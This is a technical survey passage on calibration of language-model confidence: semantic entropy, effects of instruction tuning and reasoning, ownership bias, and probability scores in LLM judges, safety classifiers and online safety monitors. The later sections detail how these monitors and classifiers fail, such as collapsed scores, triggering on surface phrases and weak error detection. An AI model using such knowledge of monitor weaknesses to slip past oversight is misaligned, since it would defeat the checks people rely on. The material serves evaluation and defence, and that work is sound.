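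### Ambiguous questions

Semantic entropy can also be high when a model knows the answer to every reasonable interpretation of a question. Walha and colleagues give the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could refer to a team or a player. If half the replies name the New York Yankees and half name Yogi Berra, the semantic entropy is 1 bit, although both answers are right. The two answers mean different things, so it would be a mistake to merge them into one class.

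The clarified questions in their method are meant to deal with this. If $Y$ is the answer and $W$ is the clarified question, the total uncertainty is

$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_W[H(Y \mid W)] + \text{uncertainty due to ambiguity}.$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains after the question is clarified. In the baseball example, the model always names the Yankees when asked about teams and Berra when asked about players, so this term is zero and the full one bit of uncertainty comes from the question's ambiguity.

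Walha and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA, which contains real questions, and AmbigInst, which contains artificial instructions. They again used AUROC, this time to measure how often an ambiguous question got a higher score than a clear one.

| Test | Model | Semantic entropy | Ambiguity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Phi-4 | .533 | .692 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 4 Maverick | .461 | .604 |
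| AmbigInst | Phi-4 | .606 | .864 |
| AmbigInst | Llama 4 Maverick | .559 | .860 |

On the real questions, semantic entropy was about as high for clear questions as for ambiguous ones. This suggests that ambiguity, though it can cause false alarms, isn't a major source of high entropy there, perhaps because models often settle on one interpretation. The results also show that low semantic entropy is no evidence that a question was clear. The ambiguity term did much better on the artificial instructions, but on real questions it still often failed to distinguish clear questions from ambiguous ones.

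## Comparisons of models before and after further training

A model's training partly determines whether its confidence scores match its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options. They tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced an option.

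*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. These models looked miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 mostly corrected them on several tests. At that temperature, an answer letter with a probability of .97 drops to .68 if the other three letters have .01 each. Since such a simple adjustment worked, RLHF had probably made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), expected calibration error also rose after further training, though OpenAI didn't analyse how the scores themselves had shifted.

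These results don't show whether a model is calibrated when it answers freely, because a single-letter answer leaves little room for different wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed and tested a theory of when a model that answers freely should be calibrated.

### Why predicting tokens can calibrate meanings

In the theory, a model's confidence $c(x)$ on a question $x$ is the total probability it assigns to its most probable meaning class. The model is calibrated over meanings if this confidence matches how often that class is right.

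Suppose a base model is overconfident, and its top answer is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is .70. On those questions, it could multiply the probability of every string that expresses its top answer by 6/7, and that of every other string by 4/3. Its confidence would fall to .60, and the relative probabilities of different wordings of the same answer wouldn't change. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives to the actual text, and this change would lower that loss by

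$$.6\log_2\tfrac{6}{7} + .4\log_2\tfrac{4}{3} = .033 \text{ bits per question.}$$

A miscalibrated model therefore has a way to reduce its training loss. To state this in general, let $\tau$ be any function that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence, and define an adjusted model by

$$p_\tau(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\tau(c(x))\cdot \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is in the top class}]\bigr).$$

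The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so only strings in the top class get the extra factor before the probabilities are rescaled. In the example, $\tau(.70)$ is about −.44. The theorem is that

$$\text{the model is calibrated} \iff \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)] \le \mathbb{E}[-\log p_\tau(y \mid x)] \text{ for every } \tau.$$

A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The proof uses the slope of the loss at zero adjustment, which is the average of $\tau(c)$ times the difference between confidence and correctness (1 or 0). This average is zero for every $\tau$ only if confidence equals accuracy at each confidence level, which is the definition of calibration. Because the loss is convex in the size of the adjustment, a zero slope means that the loss is already at its minimum. Nakkiran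 and colleagues also prove that a model is nearly calibrated when such adjustments could barely lower its loss.

The theorem applies to any grouping of strings, even grouping replies by their number of vowels, so it can't explain by itself why models would be calibrated over meanings in particular. That explanation needs two more steps, which have been only partly proved.

One assumption is that pretraining removes any error the model could easily learn to fix. This is plausible because developers train base models to lower the loss that such errors increase, and they monitor that loss closely on held-out text.

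The other step concerns which fixes are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Canberra" less likely as an answer, it has to adjust its first token, even when that token is only "The". The right adjustment multiplies each next-token probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g,$$

and then rescales, where $g$ is the chance that a reply continuing with that token will end up in the top class. With the same $\tau$ as before, the factor is .64 for a token that always leads to Canberra, .82 for one that leads there half the time, and 1 for one that never does. The model can only make this adjustment if it has a good estimate of $g$ before it has written the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could do the rest, but not that training would find it.

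They conclude that a base model should be calibrated over meanings when it can predict, before it starts writing, how often it would give each class of answer. It doesn't need to predict which answer is right. The questions also have to resemble the training data, so the theory doesn't imply calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. However, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the prompt included the answer options.

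### Testing three predictions

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It also implies that calibration can break when further training uses something other than the text-prediction loss, or when the model reasons before answering, because it may be unable to predict where its reasoning will lead.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, the second of which contains mostly competition-level problems, and two factual datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after reasoning step by step. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1 and used the share that gave the most common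 answer as the model's confidence. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Calibration was about as good for full-sentence answers as for single-word answers, even though the worked examples varied their sentence structure to encourage different phrasings. This is good evidence that a model can spread its probability over many wordings while the total for each meaning still matches how often that meaning is correct.

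Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. To find out which kind of training was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained on sample replies, and a version then trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies to train a model to favour the reply that people or another model preferred. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory because training on sample replies, unlike DPO, uses the same loss as pretraining.

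The Mistral comparison is closer to a controlled experiment than most because it adds one training stage at a time to the same model. But it covers a single lineage, and the stages differ in their data as well as their loss. Nakkiran and colleagues state the claim more broadly in the abstract of their version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, writing that instruction tuning systematically breaks calibration. Even the narrower pattern of damage after further training has exceptions. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL, two families of models that take images as well as text, and found that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it harmed it. LLaVA learns from sample replies at that stage, so its result, at least, is compatible with the theory.

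Reasoning made base models underconfident on both mathematics datasets. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the right number, and the other 20 make different errors and reach many different wrong numbers. The most common answer is right, but its share, which is the model's confidence, is only .60. If most problems are like this, the most common answer is right nearly every time, while average confidence is far below 1. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

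The base models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they answered immediately, so the subject matter can't explain the miscalibration. Only the prompt and the resulting style of answer changed, which is strong evidence that reasoning causes the miscalibration. It is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation, that the model can't predict its own answer in advance.

To test that explanation, the researchers trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. When a model reasons before answering, the add-on has to predict the answer without the reasoning. Three answer styles gave 15 cases, and calibration tended to be good where the add-on predicted well. However, most of the poorly predicted cases involved reasoning, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between reasoning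 and answering directly. The one other poorly predicted case, the smallest model answering in full sentences, was also miscalibrated, and it is more informative because it didn't involve reasoning.

### How letter probabilities collapse

Calibration error doesn't describe how further training changed a model's scores. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, examined the scores directly in up to 20 open models from several developers. In one experiment, base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models answered about 25,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GPQA and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. The models were given three worked examples in the prompt and asked to answer with a single letter.

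Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was correct. The researchers call this polarization. It appeared in most model families, though Mistral's models were a notable exception. Calibration error usually rose with polarization.

Once scores have collapsed in this way, ECE mostly measures how hard the test is. If a model gives every answer a confidence of .99, its ECE is .04 on a test where it gets 95% right and .54 on a test where it gets 45% right, but its scores are useless for finding errors on either test. This is why Müller and colleagues plotted the distribution of scores alongside the ECE.

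They also argue that no later correction can recover information from collapsed scores. Their evidence doesn't fully support this claim, because they argued against a temperature experiment instead of running one. Scores of .999 and .99999 look the same on an ordinary plot, but with two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns them into .94 and .99. If answers with the higher score are more often correct, the difference is still useful. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature correction worked for their RLHF models, and Nakkiran and colleagues cite work by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh in which chat models' probabilities were miscalibrated but still predicted correctness. An evaluator should therefore check whether differences between high scores predict correctness before discarding them.

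Müller and colleagues tried four prompts and used the one with the highest average probability on the answer letters, but it suited instruction-tuned models much better than base models. The instruction-tuned models put .99 of their probability on the four letters, compared with .24 for the base models. The researchers renormalised over the letters, since calibration was misleading otherwise. This greatly improved the calibration of one Mistral base model, because most of its apparent lack of confidence came from the answer format. They left out Gemma 3's base model because none of the letters appeared among its 20 most probable tokens.

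Reasoning models differed by developer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral, the letter probabilities concentrated on one option, much as they did in instruction-tuned models. In Qwen3 and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probabilities remained spread out and were about as well calibrated as in base models, or better. Müller and colleagues observed that Qwen3 and the R1-trained models explored several options in their reasoning, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. They hypothesize that differences in training explain this, but the developers haven't published enough detail to test it.

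This pattern is based on only six reasoning models, and the result for Magistral is particularly uncertain. Magistral often kept reasoning until it reached the length limit, so the researchers cut its reasoning off and added a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that it should now give a single letter. The letter probabilities that followed may differ from those the model would have produced if it had finished reasoning by itself.

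### Instruction tuning and the chat template

An instruction-tuned model normally receives its prompt in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's text and the assistant's. Comparisons of base and tuned models therefore often change both the training and the prompt format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by also running tuned models without the template.

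The comparison covers six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. Every prompt ended with "Answer:", so the next token was expected to be a letter. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), computed over all four options instead of only the chosen one.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .066 | .118 | .167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .057 | .080 | .109 |
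| Qwen3 4B | .043 | .240 | .242 |
| Qwen3 30B | .040 | .113 | .137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .062 | .384 | .421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .103 | .223 | .245 |

Tuning raised expected calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7. The models became worse at indicating when they were wrong, even though tuning improved their accuracy by 3.7 points.

The template comparison is an experiment, because the same model answered the same questions with and without the template. But the wording of the instruction also changed slightly, which could account for part of such a small difference. The larger effect comes from comparing released base and tuned models, and their developers changed many things between the two versions. The whole process harmed calibration in these six pairs, but the comparison does not identify which part was responsible.

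The researchers then asked the models to judge each option's correctness using P(True), a stated percentage or a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Tuned models had a higher ECE than their base versions in every case, with or without the template. But the template's effect was inconsistent, lowering the ECE in 6 of the 18 combinations of model and method.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a more striking effect of format when they changed who seemed to have given the answer. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's reply, by 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for the verbal scale. They call this ownership bias. GPT-5.2 showed it too, with increases of 7.6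 to 22.2 points.

In normal use, some extra confidence could be reasonable, since a model's choice of an answer is evidence that it found the answer plausible. In this experiment, however, the researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's reply in turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. The options exclude one another, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. Putting the answers in the user's message instead lowered this to between 135% and 243% and reduced ECE by 10 to 26 points. The content was the same in both cases, so format directly affected confidence, and an evaluator can reduce this effect without retraining the model.

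### Does calibration survive long reasoning?

In their other experiment, Müller and colleagues concluded that agreement among final answers stayed well calibrated even after long reasoning, while three other confidence scores failed. This seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' findings. The experiment covered 685,000 long replies to questions from seven datasets in science, mathematics and general knowledge. Average reply length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, to 2,403 on GPQA.

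Stated confidence took only a few values, most of them high, and had no visible relationship with accuracy in instruction-tuned models. It was somewhat better in the gpt-oss models on hard questions. P(True) was often close to 1 for both right and wrong answers, which Müller and colleagues attribute to the same collapse that affects answer letters. Claim-conditioned probability fell towards zero because Müller and colleagues multiplied it over every token in a reply. Even if each token had a value of .99, a 286-token reply would score .06, and a 2,403-token reply about 3 in 100 billion. Fadeeva and colleagues designed the method for single claims, so its failure here is weak evidence of how it performs in its intended use.

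Müller and colleagues present their result on agreement as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' work, which they describe as limited to short, single-step answers. That description is wrong, because Nakkiran and colleagues did test reasoning and found that it broke calibration. The two studies differ in many respects:

| | Nakkiran and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reasoned | Base and instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned and reasoning |
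| Tasks with reasoning | Mathematics | Science, mathematics and general knowledge |
| Questions per dataset | Up to 10,000 | 250 |
| Replies per prompt | 50 | 10 |
| Multiple-choice questions | None | Each option judged separately as right or wrong |
| What gets a score | The most common answer | Every reply |
| Main evidence | Smoothed calibration error and plots | Plots and correlations |

The choice of models explains only part of the disagreement. The consistent underconfidence was in base models, which Müller and colleagues left out of this experiment because those models handled long answers poorly. But both studies included GSM8K and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Ministral 8B, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were generally underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned.

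The scoring method probably matters more. For a multiple-choice question, Müller and colleagues asked the model about one option at a time and drew ten yes-or-no judgements. If these split 7 to 3, scoring only the majority, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, would give one result with a confidence of .7. Scoring every reply gives seven results at .7 and three at .3, and exactly one of these groups is right. Across the dataset, accuracy at .3 must therefore equal one minus accuracy at .7, whatever the model answers.

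Scoring every reply makes a high correlation easy to get. Suppose the majority is right 95% of the time, whether the split is 6 to 4 or 10 to 0. Agreement is then badly calibrated, because 60% agreement goes with 95% accuracy. But when every reply gets a score, accuracy is .05 for scores from .1 to .4, .50 at .5, and .95 from .6 upwards. The correlation between score and accuracy is then .90 if each level counts equally, as in Müller and colleagues' summary. So underconfidence of the kind that Nakkiran and colleagues found could be present without lowering the correlation much.

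Open numerical answers can produce a similar result. If six of ten replies give the right number and the other four each give a different wrong number, the right replies score .6 and the wrong ones .1. The score separates right replies from wrong ones perfectly, even though .6 is far below the right replies' accuracy of 1.

Müller and colleagues also examined the calibration plots, which can reveal such gaps, and describe the plots as well aligned. But their datasets were small. If 25 questions share a level of agreement and the true accuracy is .80, the standard error of the measured accuracy is .08, so a moderate gap would be hard to distinguish from noise. Judging each option separately also makes part of the task easy, since three of the four options are wrong and a model can often reject an implausible one every time.

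Their results are good evidence that replies with more agreement tend to be more accurate after long reasoning. They don't establish that 60% agreement means a 60% chance of being right, and in the more direct test on mathematics, it often didn't. The ranking is reliable enough for deciding which answers to check first. A fixed cut-off, such as accepting anything above 80% agreement, needs testing on questions with known answers, using the same model and the same style of reasoning.

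## Probability signals in judges, safety classifiers and monitors

An oversight signal is a score that helps people or software decide whether to trust a model's output, block it or send it for review. Token probabilities are a natural choice because a model computes them anyway and a continuous score lets a developer choose how cautious to be. But they also reflect the model's bias toward particular labels or formats, which can then affect decisions about safety.

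### Weighting a judge's grades by probability

Judges often give several responses the same grade. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to grade responses to 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, and two thirds of the comparisons between similar responses to the same prompt were ties.

G-Eval, a grading method from 2023, breaks such ties by averaging the possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities:

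$$\text{score} = \sum_s s \times p(s).$$

Suppose a judge grading from 1 to 5 gives one response a probability of .30 for a 3, .60 for a 4 and .10 for a 5. Averaging the grades by probability gives a score of 3.8. If another response gets .10, .60 and .30 for the same grades, its score is 4.2. The most probable grade is 4 in both cases, so ordinary grading would produce a tie. AlpacaEval 2.0 similarly uses a judge's probabilities when comparing each response with one from a reference model. If the judge gives the new response a .70 probability of being the better one, it earns .70 of a win instead of a whole one.

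The weighted average doesn't show how unsure the judge is, since probabilities of .50 on 2 and .50 on 4 give the same score as certainty about 3. A preference for the token "4", or for the first response shown, also affects the average as if it were a judgement of quality. If further training has pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1, the average is nearly always a whole number, so it breaks few ties.

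Asking the judge to compare two responses directly is another way to reduce ties. On 7,000 pairs of responses, Landesberg found that this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Picking the judge's favourite captured 61% of the possible improvement over picking at random, up from 21% when the judge graded each response separately. Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made both figures look better.

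### Safety classifiers

Safety classifiers are models that check requests or responses for harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category of harm. Evaluators usually divide each label token's probability by the sum of both probabilities, which hides the listed mass, the total probability the model gave to the two labels combined.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open classifiers on 12 datasets. Even the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. Calibration also depended on which model had written the responses. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses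 from Zephyr, though both groups of responses were small.

One of their results doesn't fit the general picture of overconfidence. On jailbreaks (requests designed to get around safety training), WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 92.8% implies an accuracy of at least 86.6%. If both figures cover the same requests, overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the calibration error, and the rest must come from correct verdicts with low confidence.

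The classifiers also judged the request when they should have judged the response. When the researchers replaced the response with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after a harmless request and 16% after a harmful one, although a blank response is harmless in both cases. Correcting for label preference can't fix this, because the labels are the same and only the request differs.

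Newer classifiers still have calibration problems. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing classifiers with their own, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful examples above harmless ones, but it was less well calibrated than LLaDA-Guard, with an ECE of .138 compared with .088. When they revealed a request a few words at a time, the existing classifiers' scores often jumped to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", even when the full request was harmless.

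LLaDA-Guard doesn't use the probability of a verdict token. It estimates how probable the text $x$ would be under each label:

$$\text{score} = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}).$$

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. Both terms concern the same text, so unusual wording lowers both and its effect partly cancels out. The flipped questions that Holtzman and colleagues used work similarly. This is a sensible way to reduce form uncertainty, but LLaDA-Guard also differs from Qwen3Guard in its base model and training data, which may explain some of its better calibration.

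Reasoning before the verdict can make the scores harder to use. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares GuardReasoner-VL, which writes about 238 tokens before its verdict, with ResponseGuard, which outputs a probability of harm directly. ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which a temperature correction reduced to 1.5%. For GuardReasoner-VL, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless cases, GuardReasoner-VL caught only about a tenth as many harmful cases as it usually does. The two classifiers also differ in other ways, so reasoning alone may not explain the problem.

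### Monitors that use the writer's own probabilities

Some monitors check a response while a model is still writing it. The signal that takes the least computation is the probability of each token the model writes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared this signal with an external grader that judges each step of a mathematical solution. The solutions came from Mistral 7B Instruct, which gets about 26% of the problems right. The monitor raised an alarm if the log-probability of the least probable token in a step fell below a threshold. Using this minimum worked better than other ways of combining the token log-probabilities.

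With false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the log-probability monitor caught about half of the wrong ones, while the external grader caught over 90%. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 30%, so the log-probabilities provided some information, but not much. One likely reason is that the least probable token in a step may be an unusual word choice rather than a mathematical mistake. The grader is less affected by this problem because it evaluates whether the step is correct, but it requires an extra pass through a second model at every step.

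A specialised grader isn't always available, and a general one can do worse. In the same study, grading by the probability that Llama Guard gave to "safe" caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. A classifier trained for the other safety dataset caught nearly all of that dataset's harmful responses.

Schirmer and colleagues set the alarm threshold on labelled cases. If $k$ of $n$ safe cases set off the alarm, they choose the most sensitive threshold for which

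$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted rate of false alarms. With 99 safe cases and a limit of 5%, at most four may set off the alarm. With fewer than 19 safe cases, no threshold can meet that limit. The rule keeps the average false-alarm rate within the limit as long as future cases resemble the labelled ones. It works for any score, calibrated or not, but it can't make a weak signal catch more errors.

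### A judge's yes/no probability and its internal signals

A judge can also be asked whether an answer is correct, with the probability of "yes" as the score. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compared this score with a probe of the judge's internal activations just before it gives its verdict. Three open models each solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. The score was the total probability of "yes" tokens divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no" tokens.

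The researchers asked how many wrong answers each score would catch if people could review only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores.

| Model | Problems | Share of answers wrong | AUROC, yes/no | AUROC, probe | Errors caught, yes/no | Errors caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 6.1% | .848 | .879 | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 8.1% | .873 | .858 | 30.8% | 40.2% |
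| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.8% | .697 | .813 | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 18.4% | .822 | .914 | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 27.0% | .848 | .888 | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 49.4% | .696 | .865 | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe caught more errors in all six cases, even for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, where its AUROC was slightly lower. This is possible because AUROC summarises the whole ranking, while a 5% review depends only on the lowest-ranked answers. The small gain for Llama 3.1 on MATH is misleading. Nearly half of the model's answers were wrong, so reviewing 5% of them could catch at most about 10% of the errors, and the probe reached that limit.

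If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $r$ is the share of errors caught and $b$ is the share of answers reviewed, then the error rate among the unreviewed answers is

$$\pi\,\frac{1-r}{1-b}.$$

For Gemma 3 on GSM8K, this gives .061 × .737/.95 = 4.7% with the yes/no score and 3.3% with the probe.

The researchers trained the probe on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, which gave it an advantage over the yes/no score, which needed no training. The probe transferred badly, however. When they trained it on one set of problems and used it on the other, the yes/no score had a higher AUROC in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and the permitted answer length changed along with the problems, so any of these changes could have caused the drop. An evaluator without labelled answers from the intended use is probably better off with the yes/no score.

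The study also gives a reason to keep extreme scores. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, 1,260 of the 1,319 yes/no scores were within .02 of 0 or 1. Reducing each score to a yes or no lowered the AUROC from .873 to .582, so most of the information was in small differences between scores, such as .99 and .9999.

### Sending doubtful cases to review

Developers can run a classifier that needs little compute on every case and send the doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person. When ResponseGuard deferred the half of cases where it was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. People could rarely review that many cases, but a stronger model might handle most of them.

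*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step before human review. When the judge's uncertainty is above a threshold, the system searches the web for evidence and judges the case again. Only the cases that remain uncertain go to a person. The researchers set the thresholds on human-labeled cases to limit the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives.

The expected benefit of reviewing a case is the chance that the verdict is wrong multiplied by the harm the error would do, so low confidence isn't the only reason to review. A verdict with a 5% chance of being wrong deserves review more than one with a 30% chance if its error would do 20 times the harm. Landesberg found that the gap between a judge's grades was slightly related to whether its choice was right, but almost unrelated to how much a better choice would have gained. Sending the prompts with the smallest gaps to review therefore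 didn't target the worst mistakes.

### A procedure for separating content from form

Any procedure that uses token probabilities to separate uncertainty about content from uncertainty about wording and format needs an interface that returns those probabilities. Among the three commercial model families Hsiao checked, only some of OpenAI's GPT models now return them. Commercial interfaces that return probabilities usually do so for only the 20 most probable tokens. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, that limit changed the AUROC of the yes/no score by less than .0001, because "yes" and "no" were nearly always among the top 20. But the limit matters when scoring a string the model would rarely write. *CorrectGuard* (2026) leaves prompted commercial models out of its calibration comparison because their interfaces generally don't return probabilities for arbitrary outputs.

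With access to these probabilities, an evaluator can proceed as follows.

1. Declare the verdicts. Before looking at any scores, the evaluator lists the possible verdicts, including one for "cannot tell", and the tokens that count as each. Doing this later would make it easy to choose whichever grouping gave the best results. It takes some time to read sample replies, but no extra computation.

2. Record the listed mass, and how often the reply leads with a verdict. A normalised score doesn't show how small the listed mass is. Villuri and colleagues recommend publishing the rate at which a judge leads with a verdict alongside any measure of position bias, because measuring it takes one pass through the model and no labels. Generating a few hundred full replies as well costs more, but shows how often the final verdict differs from the first token.

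3. Pool the tokens that express the same verdict, such as "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front. Otherwise a change in capitalisation can look like doubt. This needs no further passes, but the evaluator has to check the list. On Gemma 3, a loose rule for "no" matched 765 tokens, including those for "not" and "November". In Gulati and Wunder's experiments this hardly affected the results, but it could matter more for a monitor that often opens with ordinary prose.

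4. Balance the labels and the order. The evaluator runs each case again with the letters swapped, and a judge that compares two responses should also see them in both orders. This shows how much of the score comes from the letter or position, at the price of twice as many passes, or four times as many if both change separately. It doesn't suit a classifier trained to write "safe" or "unsafe", because swapping those words would change what they mean.

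5. Repeat the case over several paraphrases of the instructions, and record the spread of the scores as a separate number. An average of .60 could come from three scores of .60 or from .30, .60 and .90, and the second case deserves more suspicion. Five paraphrases with two label orders take ten passes, though each pass only needs the next token and not a full reply.

6. Calibrate on labelled cases, using the same model, prompts and settings as in normal use. The corrected score still isn't the chance that the verdict is right, and the relationship between the two can change with the prompt. Collecting labels is usually the most expensive step, and the evaluator must repeat it after any major change. An overall calibration check can also miss opposite errors in different groups. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats biases towards longer responses or the judge's own model family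 as calibration errors within groups, and corrects them together using cases that people have labelled.

7. Send cases with low listed mass to review. In these cases the score depends on a small part of what the monitor might write. The cost is reviewers' time, so the cut-off has to depend on how many cases they can handle. Labelled cases can show whether low listed mass really goes with more errors for that monitor, since a small remainder is sometimes informative.

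### A worked example

Suppose a monitor must decide whether a message is harmful, and its first-token probabilities are as follows.

| Labels | A | B | Unlisted | Normalised score for "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = harmful, B = harmless | .60 | .20 | .20 | .75 |
| A = harmless, B = harmful | .50 | .30 | .20 | .375 |

With a cut-off of .50, the monitor would block the message under one labelling and allow it under the other. To separate the two influences, suppose that the monitor's preference for A multiplies the odds by the same factor $b$ in both rows, and let $c$ be the odds of harmful to harmless without that preference. This is the two-option case of the assumption behind PriDe. The odds in favour of "harmful" are then

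$$c \times b = \frac{.60}{.20} = 3, \qquad \frac{c}{b} = \frac{.30}{.50} = .6.$$

Multiplying the equations gives $c^2 = 1.8$, so $c = 1.34$. Dividing them gives $b^2 = 5$, so $b = 2.24$. The content score is 1.34/2.34 = .57, and the monitor's bias toward A is 2.24 to 1. If A always comes first in the list, this figure includes any position bias.

The .57 score leaves out the .20 probability of replies that open with an unlisted token. If those replies all ended in "harmful", the odds would be .80 to .20 in the first row and .50 to .50 in the second, and the content score would be .67. If they all ended in "harmless", the odds would be .60 to .40 and .30 to .70, and the score would be .44. The unlisted replies could therefore change the verdict. They might also end in "cannot tell", and then neither score would be right.

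The evaluator could narrow this range by looking at the other tokens. If .15 of the missing .20 in each row is on the words "harmful" and "harmless", that .15 can be added to the pooled totals. If it is on "Let" or "The", the evaluator would need full replies to see which verdict follows. Generating 100 replies in each row would produce about 20 that open with an unlisted token, enough to tell whether most of them give the same verdict.

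Suppose that two paraphrases of the instructions give content scores of .48 and .71. The evaluator records the average of the three scores, .59, and their range, .23. Suppose also that of 200 labelled messages with averages between .55 and .65, 60 were harmful. The estimated chance of harm is then 30%, with a standard error of about 3 points. Whether to block the message depends on how serious a mistake would be, but the large range and the unlisted .20 are good reasons to send it to review.

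### When a correction discards information

Swapping letters is fairly safe because the letters have no meaning of their own. Correcting for a preference between words such as "safe" and "unsafe" is riskier, because the preference may be partly justified. Liu and colleagues tried three corrections on safety classifiers. The first was a temperature chosen on a separate dataset. The second was contextual calibration, which here divides each label's probability by its probability for a blank input. The third was batch calibration, which divides each label's probability by its average over a batch of real cases. *UniGuard* (2026) uses the first two as baselines. The table shows their effect on average ECE, in percent.

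| Classifier | Checks | Uncorrected | Temperature | Blank-input correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Requests | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Requests | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| WildGuard | Requests | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard | Responses | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Responses | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | Responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

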